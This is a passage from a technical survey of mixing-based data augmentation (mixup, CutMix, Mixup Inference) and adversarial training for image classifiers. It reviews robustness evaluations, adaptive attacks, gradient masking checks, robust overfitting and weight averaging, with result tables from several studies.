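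Soft labels can also make an attack easier, because they prevent the extreme confidence that can mask gradients. Their overall effect on an attack therefore needs to be measured.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a smoother decision boundary. If that boundary also lay further from the images, the network would be more robust, and its accuracy under PGD should rise too. Pang and colleagues' mixup network had at most 1% accuracy under targeted PGD, so nearly all of its margins were still smaller than 8/255. A misleading gradient more likely explains why a network does well under FGSM and fails under PGD, though neither study measured gradients directly.

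### Problems with the 2025 PGD scores

Wang and colleagues' PGD scores are probably too high. On CIFAR-100, all three networks in the table had higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, and the mixup network's accuracy was twice as high. With equal budgets, PGD should reduce accuracy at least about as much as FGSM, since it can correct its direction at each step.

The same problem affects their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 48.95% accuracy under FGSM and 68.00% under ten-step PGD. Wang and colleagues say that a high PGD score is expected because the network trained on the same attack, but this doesn't explain why one step did more damage than ten. PGD's step size may have been too small, or the two attacks may have had different budgets. The evaluation section doesn't give a test budget, and the attacks don't include AutoAttack.

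This uncertainty also affects the paper's own method, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter. It trains a generator network to produce perturbations of up to 0.03, about 8/255, that raise a classifier's loss. The classifier's parameters are random and change every epoch, so the generator can't specialise in one classifier. Wang and colleagues then freeze the generator and use it to perturb the final network's training images.

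Combined with soft labels, random erasing and AugMix (which blends altered copies of the same image), this method gave 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% accuracy under PGD. An adversarially trained network scored 68% under the same attack, so only a stronger attack could show how much of the robustness is real. If the 48.83% held up, it would be remarkable for training without adversarial examples made against the current model.

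### Attacks without gradients and ordinary distortions

Wang and colleagues tested an attack that changes individual pixels and uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients can't affect it. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.28% without augmentation, 23.43% with mixup and 39.07% with CutMix. On SVHN, accuracy was 66.89% without augmentation, 59.70% with mixup and 65.36% with CutMix, so mixing gave no benefit there. RandAugment did better than both mixing methods on each dataset.

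Training on mixed samples helps more reliably against image changes that were not chosen to cause errors. Verma and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on rotated, sheared and rescaled images, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Change to the test images | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 52.96 | 55.55 | 60.08 |
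| Rotation up to 40° | 33.82 | 37.73 | 42.13 |
| Shearing up to 28.6° | 55.92 | 58.16 | 62.85 |
| Zooming in to 80% of the width | 47.95 | 52.18 | 52.70 |
| Zooming in to 60% of the width | 12.68 | 13.75 | 11.49 |
| Zooming out to 140% of the width | 19.34 | 41.81 | 45.29 |

Manifold Mixup was best in every row except the stronger zoom-in, where it was slightly worse than no mixing. Both methods more than doubled accuracy on images zoomed out to 140%. Some of these changes move pixel values much further than 8/255, so the size of a change does not reliably predict whether a mixup network will withstand it. In Yun and colleagues' tests with partly hidden ImageNet images, CutMix helped considerably and mixup only slightly, probably because CutMix trains the network to recognise partly visible objects.

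## Attacks adapted to a mixing defence

A defender can mix images at prediction time as well as during training. Pang and colleagues proposed Mixup Inference, which blends each input with several clean images and averages the network's outputs. The method scored well until other researchers designed an attack for it.

### How Mixup Inference works

For an input x, the defence draws K clean images s₁, …, s_K and computes

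ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ z( λx + (1 − λ)sₖ )

Here z gives the network's logits, and the defence predicts the class with the highest average logit. The mixing weight λ is fixed, unlike in mixup training. The instructions for Pang and colleagues' code set it to 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model.

The predicted-label version draws the clean images from the class the network predicts for x, and the other-label version draws them from the remaining classes. A combined version uses both, and compares the predicted-label result with a threshold to detect adversarial inputs.

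If an attacker has added a perturbation δ, each blend contains only part of it:

λ(x + δ) + (1 − λ)sₖ = [ λx + (1 − λ)sₖ ] + λδ

At λ = 0.5, blending shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4/255, but it shrinks the original image by the same factor, so the attack can still succeed. Suppose a linear two-class model gives an image a score of 3, and an attack lowers the score to −2. If the clean images have an average score of zero, blending halves these scores to 1.5 and −1, and the model still misclassifies the attacked image.

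Any benefit must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity. Pang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples rely on nonlinear behaviour close to an input, while mixup makes the network closer to linear between training images. Moving the input far towards another image might then disrupt a perturbation designed for the original position.

### Scores against an unaware attacker

Pang and colleagues mostly tested attackers who did not know about the blending. These attackers ran PGD on the underlying network, and the defence then classified the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, the combined version had about 31% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 3% for the mixup network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.9%.

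These adversarial examples were made for one function and classified by another, so the test resembles a transfer attack. Even so, the defence misclassified more than two thirds of the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to stronger attacks.

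The best results came from applying the other-label version to a network trained with interpolated adversarial training, which combines mixup with adversarial examples. Accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the defence, and Pang and colleagues' own adaptive attack reduced it to about 57%.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the adaptive attack did little better than the one that ignored the defence. An attack that takes a defence into account should usually do much better. The paper's main text and appendix also gave different descriptions of the adaptive attack, so they read the code. The attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting perturbations.

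Averaging finished perturbations can leave much of the perturbation budget unused. If ten of fifteen runs raise a pixel by 8/255 and the other five lower it by the same amount, the average change is only about 2.7/255. The average may also fail where the separate perturbations succeed, because the network is nonlinear.

Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends inside the attack, treating the blending and the network as one function and computing the gradient through all of it. They used as many blends as the defence did. For the other-label version, this meant 15 blends at each of 50 PGD steps, or 750 passes forward and back through the network for each image. They drew new clean images at every step and again when they tested the result, so the perturbation could not depend on one particular draw.

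The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. All four rows use the network with interpolated adversarial training.

| Defence and attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No blending at prediction time | 42.5 |
| Mixup Inference, unaware attacker | 63.4 |
| Mixup Inference, Pang and colleagues' adaptive attack | about 57 |
| Mixup Inference, Tramèr and colleagues' attack | 43.9 |

The apparent benefit of blending fell from about 21 percentage points to 1.4. The adversarial training can explain nearly all the remaining robustness. Tramèr and colleagues thought more steps or repeated runs would probably lower the accuracy further, but they stopped there because each run needed so much computation.

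They tested only the other-label version, which Pang and colleagues had suggested. There is therefore no adaptive result to compare with the 31% for the combined version on an ordinary mixup network. An adaptive attack would probably remove most of that 31%, because the underlying network has almost no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they examined. One group, which they do not name, did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The instructions with Pang and colleagues' code, which they last updated in July 2020, contain no reply to the re-evaluation.

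### What "adaptive" means when only the training changes

Most mixing defences, including mixup, CutMix and noisy mixup, change only how the network is trained. At prediction time it is an ordinary differentiable network that does no blending, so an attacker with full knowledge of it can compute exact gradients.

An attack with default settings may fail. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the standard attacks on standard networks, and that any change to the training can weaken those attacks. Adapting an attack to a training-time defence therefore means choosing a suitable loss, step size, number of steps and set of starting points.

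Not all papers use "adaptive" in this sense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image. They had left attacks designed against Sabre itself to future work.

### Choosing the loss

An attack succeeds when a wrong class has the highest logit, but cross-entropy measures only the confidence in the correct class. Suppose an attack can reach either of two points where a three-class network gives these confidences, with the correct class first:

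- 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the prediction is correct;
- 0.45, 0.55 and 0, where the cross-entropy is 0.80 and the prediction is wrong.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can select a point the network still classifies correctly over one it misclassifies. Minimising the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit avoids this problem, because the difference is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. Attacking each wrong class in turn can also help, as targeted PGD did against Pang and colleagues' mixup network.

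Soft labels are another reason to try several losses. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) studied networks trained on FGSM examples with label smoothing. As the smoothing increased, the measured robustness of a ResNet-18 rose from zero to around 75%, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. Without smoothing, PGD exposed the networks' weakness. The paper proposes guiding the attack with gradients from a surrogate network. Mixup is a different training method but also uses soft labels, so a tester shouldn't assume that ordinary PGD is enough.

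Gradient masking can occur even in a network with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on images from voting ballots and found that some became so confident that their gradients were stored as zero. A modified version of AutoAttack's logit-based loss overcame this. Mixup's soft labels make this form of masking less likely.

### Tuning the attack

An attack can be weak for reasons other than its loss. Tramèr and colleagues also re-examined a defence that trains an ensemble of networks to make diverse predictions. They reduced its accuracy under attack from the reported 48% to zero by changing the settings of PGD and then adding an attack of a different kind.

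| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48 |
| Step size three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs for each image | 7 |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5 |
| That attack repeated | 0 |

The boundary-following attack starts from a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Because this attack does not depend on the gradient near the original image, it can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. A second attack that closely resembles PGD would probably have added little.

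Researchers have since tried to make this tuning more systematic. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that many robustness tests use unverified attack code and give attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations by how close they come to the best result that any attack in a large pool achieves.

Scionis and colleagues choose combinations of attacks that work well together within a fixed number of passes through the network. With up to 4,000 passes, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models under L2, even though AutoAttack used up to 7,566. These combinations make a stronger starting point, but they still don't include an attack designed for the defence under test.

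### Checks to expect in a paper

A few consistency checks can reveal a faulty evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer checklist. They warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item, so failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one.

Giving a well-designed attack more steps should never raise the model's accuracy, because the attacker can keep the best perturbation found so far. Accuracy under PGD, which takes many steps, should therefore be no higher than under FGSM, which takes one. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, mixup and CutMix both score higher under PGD than under FGSM.

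An attack should also run until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. The number needed varies by model. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that 50 steps were enough for an adversarially trained CutMix network, whereas the ensemble above needed 250. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) extended its attack from 500 to 1,000 steps to confirm that accuracy had levelled off.

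**A large perturbation budget should reduce accuracy to zero.** At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10%. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so accuracy should be zero, and anything higher means the attack isn't working properly.

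Accuracy should also fall steadily as the perturbation budget grows. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports accuracies of 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at budgets of 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the accuracy of one ballot classifier did not fall steadily, which revealed a problem with the attack.

Rankings can change with the budget and the norm, so a paper should report more than one score. *Auto-ART* (2026) found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between single-norm results and the worst result over several norms. The paper describes an automated testing system that screens for gradient masking before it reports robustness.

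**Gradient-free attacks should do no better than gradient attacks.** Gradients give an attacker extra information, so if an attack without them succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading. The comparison should cover individual images as well as averages, because two attacks can have the same success rate but succeed on different images.

AutoAttack makes this easy to check because it runs the gradient-free Square Attack last. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) reports that in most of its tests, Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the three earlier attacks had missed. Adversarial examples transferred from another network should likewise do less damage than a direct attack, and the pixel-reweighted model did have higher accuracy under a transfer attack (59.17%) than under direct PGD (43.65%).

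Random noise is a weaker test. That model's developers tried 100 random points around each image that had survived PGD and found no adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 points, but even that many would cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

If the defence is random, the attack should average the gradient over many random draws at every step. The tester should then measure how often the finished perturbation succeeds on new draws, because a single success may be luck. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a random defence based on image transformations, averages gradients this way and also compares them with the change in loss after small steps in random directions.

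That comparison detects incorrect gradients, but not correct gradients that are unhelpful. The earlier example with the score 2.2 − u − 30uv would pass it, although its gradient at the original image leads FGSM to miss an adversarial example.

A network trained with mixup has no randomness at prediction time, but PGD usually starts from a random point, so the tester should run the attack several times and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this with three runs of 20-step PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. He also recorded how the loss and the gradient's direction changed during the attack. Both looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially, so a smooth attack path doesn't show that a network is robust.

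## Mixing combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for worst-case perturbations, which mixing does not do. But adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy and tends to overfit its training images, and mixing might reduce both problems. Researchers had combined the two methods by 2019, but the gains in robustness were small or doubtful until 2021, when a team at DeepMind also averaged the network's parameters over the course of training.

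### The order of the steps

Mixing two images, xᵢ and xⱼ, with weight λ gives the plain blend x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with the usual soft label. Given a perturbation budget ε, the trainer can attack the images before mixing them, attack the blend, or optimise the attack through the mixing step.

**Attack-then-mix** runs PGD on each image separately, using that image's own label, and then blends the two adversarial examples. If PGD finds the perturbations δᵢ and δⱼ, the training sample is

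λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ) = x̃ + λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ

The combined perturbation never exceeds ε and is often smaller, because the two parts can cancel. If PGD raises a pixel by 8/255 in one image and lowers the same pixel by 8/255 in the other, that pixel in the blend changes by only 3.2/255 at λ = 0.7 and not at all at λ = 0.5. If the signs agree half the time and λ is uniform, the average change is 6/255. PGD also chose each perturbation for an unmixed image, so the combined perturbation may not harm the network's prediction on the blend.

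**Mix-then-attack** first computes the blend x̃ and its soft label, then runs PGD from x̃. The final sample is roughly the worst point for the current network in the ε-box around x̃. At α = 1, however, most of these boxes are far from any real image, so the network trains less on attacks on nearly unmixed images, which are the ones it will face.

In **joint optimisation**, PGD perturbs both original images, using the loss on their blend to update both perturbations at every step. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, by researchers at the company Mayachitra, uses this method. In the full version, PGD also adjusts λ, so the sample can move along the line between the two images to a point where the network's prediction differs most from the mixed label.

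The Mayachitra team argue that joint optimisation gives the attack a wider choice of perturbations than mixing first, but this is true only when λ can change. With λ fixed, the combined perturbation λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ can take any value from −ε to ε at each pixel and no others, so joint optimisation covers the same box around x̃ as mix-then-attack.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, use attack-then-mix, and they train on clean images as well. One training step goes as follows:

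1. Mix a batch of clean images and compute the loss against the mixed labels.
2. Run seven-step PGD on the same images, unmixed, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Mix the resulting adversarial examples and compute the loss against their mixed labels.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

The mixing method is either mixup with α = 1 or Manifold Mixup with α = 2. The baseline, adversarial training without mixing, also trains on both clean images and adversarial examples, so any difference should come from the mixing.

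The table gives percentage accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, converted from the error rates that Lamb and colleagues report. They did not test with AutoAttack, which appeared the following year.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 43.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Mixup only | 96.8 | 67.4 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.7 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 45.1 |
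| Interpolated, with mixup | 93.6 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Interpolated, with Manifold Mixup | 93.5 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 44.8 |

Adversarial training lowered this network's clean accuracy by about 8 points, and mixing recovered about three quarters of that drop. The gain in robustness shrank as the attack became stronger, from 8 points under FGSM to 1 point under seven-step PGD and zero under twenty-step PGD. Mixing alone shows the same pattern.

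Lamb and colleagues conclude that their method improves clean accuracy while keeping robustness at the same level. Most of their results support this, but on SVHN, the wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 41.6% with mixup, compared with 46.5% for adversarial training. With Manifold Mixup, it was 47.2%.

How the mixup version of adversarial training compares with standard adversarial training depends on the perturbation budget. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 attacked with 20-step PGD, the mixup version was more accurate at 2/255 (74.4% against 71.5%) but less accurate at 10/255 (21.5% against 25.3%). Its higher clean accuracy probably helps at small budgets, because small perturbations can't change many of the extra correct predictions.

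Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking by increasing the attack to 1,000 steps at 5/255. Accuracy barely fell after the first 100 steps. At a budget of 50/255 every attack succeeded, and adversarial examples transferred from other networks did less damage than direct attacks. These results make severe masking unlikely, but all the attacks were variants of PGD on the same loss.

Lamb and colleagues suggest that mixing restores clean accuracy by making up for a shortage of training data and by keeping the network's features from retaining too much irrelevant detail. To test the second idea, they froze each network's features and trained a small additional network on them to fit random labels for 10,000 images, which should be harder if the features have discarded detail. The small network reached 92% accuracy with features from standard training, 97% with adversarial training and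 71% with the Manifold Mixup version of their method. The drop from adversarial training alone to the mixed version fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the discarded detail was what had lowered clean accuracy.

### The theorem and its error term

Lamb and colleagues also extend the argument that mixup limits the effect of small perturbations. Their theorem compares two quantities for the same network: the mixup loss on adversarial examples, and the loss when an attacker can move each adversarial example a little further. It states that

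adversarial mixup loss ≥ average of [ worst loss within distance rᵢ of xᵢ + δᵢ ] + error

where rᵢ = q · |cos(∇f, xᵢ + δᵢ)| · c√d

The radius has the same form as in the bound for mixup alone, with q again the average fraction by which mixing moves an image. Reducing the left side therefore also limits the loss on ordinary adversarial examples and in a small region around each. This addresses the worry that blending adversarial examples undoes the benefit of computing them. Each image has its own radius, so one badly aligned image doesn't reduce the radius for the others.

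In the earlier example with four points at (±2, ±1) and weights (1, 0), an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 moves every point straight towards the boundary, leaving each 1.5 units away. At α = 1, the extra radius is a third of that distance, or 0.5, so the bound covers a total perturbation of 1.0. The exact mixup loss on the attacked points is 0.367, which is above the exact worst loss of 0.313 for a perturbation of that size, so the inequality holds.

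For the networks the theorem covers, rᵢ is at most q times the estimated margin remaining after the attack. The extra protection is therefore greatest for images with a large margin and almost zero for those the attack has already brought close to the boundary.

The error comes from the same Taylor expansion as before and is of the order of (1 − λ)³, averaged over a distribution that favours blends close to the first image. Lamb and colleagues describe it as close to zero and illustrate this with α = 0.5, but their mixup experiments used α = 1, for which (1 − λ)³ averages 0.10. The expansion keeps the squared term, which averages 0.17, so the omitted part isn't clearly small by comparison. If the error is negative and large enough, the adversarial mixup loss can be lower than the loss it is supposed to limit.

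The theorem applies the earlier theorem's conditions to adversarial examples, so the network must classify every training image correctly even after the attack. The attack must also find the exact worst perturbation, which PGD doesn't guarantee. The theorem makes it plausible that mixing needn't weaken adversarial training, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in a real network.

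### Between-Class Adversarial Training

*Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification* (2023) describes BCAT, another form of attack-then-mix. BCAT always pairs adversarial examples from different classes, draws the mixing ratio uniformly between 0 and 1, and trains only on the blends. A second version, BCAT+, uses the contrast correction from between-class learning but doesn't subtract each image's mean. In an equal blend, the correction multiplies everything by 1.41, including the perturbation. Where both images have changed by 8/255 in the same direction, the perturbation can therefore reach 11.3/255.

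BCAT's developers claim that it moves the classes further apart in feature space. They cite t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay together. The adversarial examples of different classes overlap less in these plots after BCAT than after ordinary adversarial training. But t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between groups of points, and even a real increase in feature distance doesn't necessarily enlarge the margin, so accuracy under attack is better evidence.

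The next table gives percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD with a stated budget of 8/255. The developers didn't use AutoAttack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and its perturbed version.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
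| Adversarial training | 86.3 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 92.9 | 72.7 |
| TRADES | 81.3 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 34.9 | 93.3 | 76.0 |
| BCAT | 86.3 | 61.7 | 67.5 | 41.1 | 94.3 | 76.3 |
| BCAT+ | 86.3 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 41.8 | 94.3 | 76.6 |

The networks were a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 for SVHN. BCAT+ improved on adversarial training by 2 to 4 points on each dataset, and it also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 3 points.

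These scores are probably not comparable with others at 8/255. BCAT's developers scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which is twice the usual range. If they applied the budget on that scale, it equals 4/255 on the usual one. Their baseline's accuracy of 60.2% on CIFAR-10 fits this reading, since Lamb and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 56% at 5/255 and 39% at 8/255.

BCAT also depends on ordinary crops and flips. Without them, adversarial training had 55.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while BCAT had 50.0% and BCAT+ 50.6%. Both versions still raised clean accuracy by about 4 points and were more accurate than adversarial training at the smallest perturbation budget, 2/255. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues saw a similar dependence in networks without adversarial training.

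### Comparing the orders with AutoAttack

The Mayachitra team compared all three orders on a ResNet-18 and tested them with AutoAttack. They trained only on adversarial samples, without Lamb and colleagues' clean half, and drew λ with α = 0.5. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no mixing | 83.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
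| Attack-then-mix | 82.5 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Mix-then-attack | 78.5 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| Joint optimisation, λ fixed | 80.5 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| Joint optimisation, λ adjusted | 79.8 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

They ran AutoAttack in a reduced mode with fewer steps. The full version gave almost the same result for the last row, 48.6%.

Evaluation with PGD overstated the benefit of mixing. Mix-then-attack beat plain adversarial training by 2.1 points under 100-step PGD but was slightly worse under AutoAttack. Full joint optimisation gained 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. On a larger wide ResNet, joint optimisation raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 52.0% to 52.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 85.1%. Gains from Interpolated Adversarial Training and BCAT that were measured only with PGD might also be smaller under AutoAttack.

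Joint optimisation with a fixed λ scored 1.1 points higher than mix-then-attack under AutoAttack, although both search the same box. The difference may come from how the perturbations are initialised and where PGD clips them, or partly from chance, since the comparison doesn't report the spread between training runs. Each image occurs in two pairs in a batch, and giving it a separate perturbation in each pair raised the full method's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 48.7%.

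The team kept λ above 0.65 when PGD adjusted it, so the trainer never used blends from the middle of the line between two images, where the classes are evenly mixed. They also found that starting with λ values that put the blend close to an original image worked better than starting with uniformly drawn ones. The best version of the method therefore concentrates on blends near real images.

Attack-then-mix didn't improve clean accuracy here, whereas Lamb and colleagues gained almost 6 points. BCAT, which also omits clean images, left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged. This suggests that much of Lamb and colleagues' gain came from mixing the clean half of the training data, although the three studies also differ in training length.

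On CIFAR-100, where the team tested only with PGD, all three ways of combining mixing with the attack improved robustness. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 24.9% without mixing, 27.2% with attack-then-mix, 28.5% with mix-then-attack and about 29% with joint optimisation. Clean accuracy fell in each case, from 56.7% to 52.0% for the full method. The team suggest that augmentation matters more on this dataset because it has few training images per class.

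They also worried that the attack could make the soft label wrong. If PGD pushes xᵢ directly away from xⱼ by a tenth of the distance between them, a blend with λ = 0.7 lands where an unperturbed blend would have λ = 0.77. They proposed recalculating the label from the sample's position, but this raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 52.64% to 52.69%. They explain that in a space with so many dimensions, a perturbation is unlikely to point along the line between two images. Another explanation is that the formula, as printed, measures the sample's position between the two perturbed images. The sample lies at exactly λ on that line, so the label can't change.

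### Robust overfitting

Comparisons between methods of adversarial training also depend on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting. In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off.

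The fall begins shortly after the trainer first reduces the learning rate, which controls the size of the parameter updates. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD with L∞ budgets. The best value is the highest at any point in training, and the final value is the average over the last five epochs (passes through the data).

| Dataset | Budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
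| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Rice and colleagues tried reducing the learning rate more gradually, but this only smoothed the decline and lowered the peak. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Networks trained with TRADES also overfitted, and their accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end.

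The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images (here 1,000), measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the parameters that scored best. With a well-chosen stopping point, plain adversarial training matched TRADES and other newer methods. Most of the apparent advantage of those methods had come from when their developers stopped training.

Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150, a schedule similar to the one on which Rice and colleagues saw overfitting. Their wide ResNet trained with interpolation had 50.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% under ten-step PGD with a similar network, using early stopping and no mixing. The training recipes differ in other ways, and Lamb and colleagues were mainly trying to improve clean accuracy, but their baseline was clearly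 weaker than it could have been.

BCAT's training curves suggest a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training was more robust than either version of BCAT until the learning rate was first reduced. BCAT+ overtook it after that reduction, and BCAT after the second. The curves would look like this if mixing slowed robust overfitting without raising peak robustness, so an early-stopped baseline might close much of the gap.

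### Mixup against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested whether mixup and other standard remedies for overfitting improve on early stopping. They used mix-then-attack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tuned each remedy's settings. The table gives percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. They didn't use AutoAttack.

| Remedy | Final | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 | 53.3 |
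| Weight decay | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 500,000 extra images | 52.9 | 59.8 |

The final value for early stopping comes from the parameters chosen with the 1,000 held-out images, which shows that a trainer can decide when to stop without using the test set.

At the end of training, the mixup network's accuracy was 2.2 points lower than that of early stopping alone. Combining mixup with early stopping gave 53.7% accuracy, only 0.4 points above early stopping alone. Weak mixing didn't prevent overfitting, and strong mixing made the network underfit. The best setting was α = 1.4, which produces many blends near the midpoint. Of the remedies tested, only extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and they have their own drawbacks.

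Mixup lowered the peak or left it about the same, but the decline after the peak was much smaller than without mixup.

### Averaging the weights

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, the DeepMind team made use of that flatter curve. They kept a running average of the network's parameters, or weights. After every training step, they updated the averaged parameters θ′ from the current parameters θ:

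θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Training continues with θ, and the averaged network is used only for prediction. The team set τ to 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with their batches of 512 images.

Averaging networks' parameters helps for much the same reason as combining their predictions. Suppose three networks give an image scores of 1, 1 and −1.5, where a positive score is correct. The third network is wrong, but the average score, 0.17, is correct. Combining predictions works best if the networks are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If a network's output changed linearly with its parameters, averaging the parameters would give the same result as averaging the outputs. The team argue that adversarially trained networks are close enough to linear for parameter averaging to work.

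Without mixing, robust overfitting makes later versions of the network worse than earlier ones, which degrades their average. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate falls, so the trainer can average many versions of similar quality. The team compared three versions from a single CutMix run. All had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 test images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly.

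They also varied τ. With only random crops, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch, and fell with longer averages. With CutMix, longer averages always improved robust accuracy.

The table shows the effect on WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, as percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attack combines two AutoAttack components with another strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The CutMix figure without averaging is calculated from the team's reported gain for a pair of such networks.

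| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Random crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than random crops, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that mixing doesn't beat early stopping. With averaging, it was 3 points better. Mixup followed the same pattern but gained only about 1 point over random crops.

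The team mixed images before attacking them, trained with the TRADES loss, and stopped each run when performance on held-out images peaked. Attacking before mixing worked significantly worse in their experiments. When CutMix pastes a patch onto an adversarial example, it destroys the part of the perturbation underneath, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

Larger networks benefited more. The next table gives percentage accuracy with weight averaging, under the same combination of attacks.

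| Network | Crops, clean | Crops, attacked | CutMix, clean | CutMix, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 80.6 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.7 | 52.5 | 83.4 | 54.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.3 | 54.4 | 86.1 | 57.5 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.0 | 57.2 | 87.3 | 60.1 |

CutMix improved both clean and robust accuracy in the wide networks, while the two smaller networks became more robust but lost clean accuracy. The WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, reached 60.07% robust accuracy, and the full AutoAttack gave the same figure. This was the best published result at the time for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra data.

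The same network also improved under an L2 budget of 128/255, from 74.5% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 32.4%, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier model. On SVHN, the smaller WRN-28-10 gained only half a point, from 56.8% to 57.3%. The team expected this because SVHN images often show several digits, so a pasted patch can add a digit that makes the label ambiguous.

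### Checks for gradient masking

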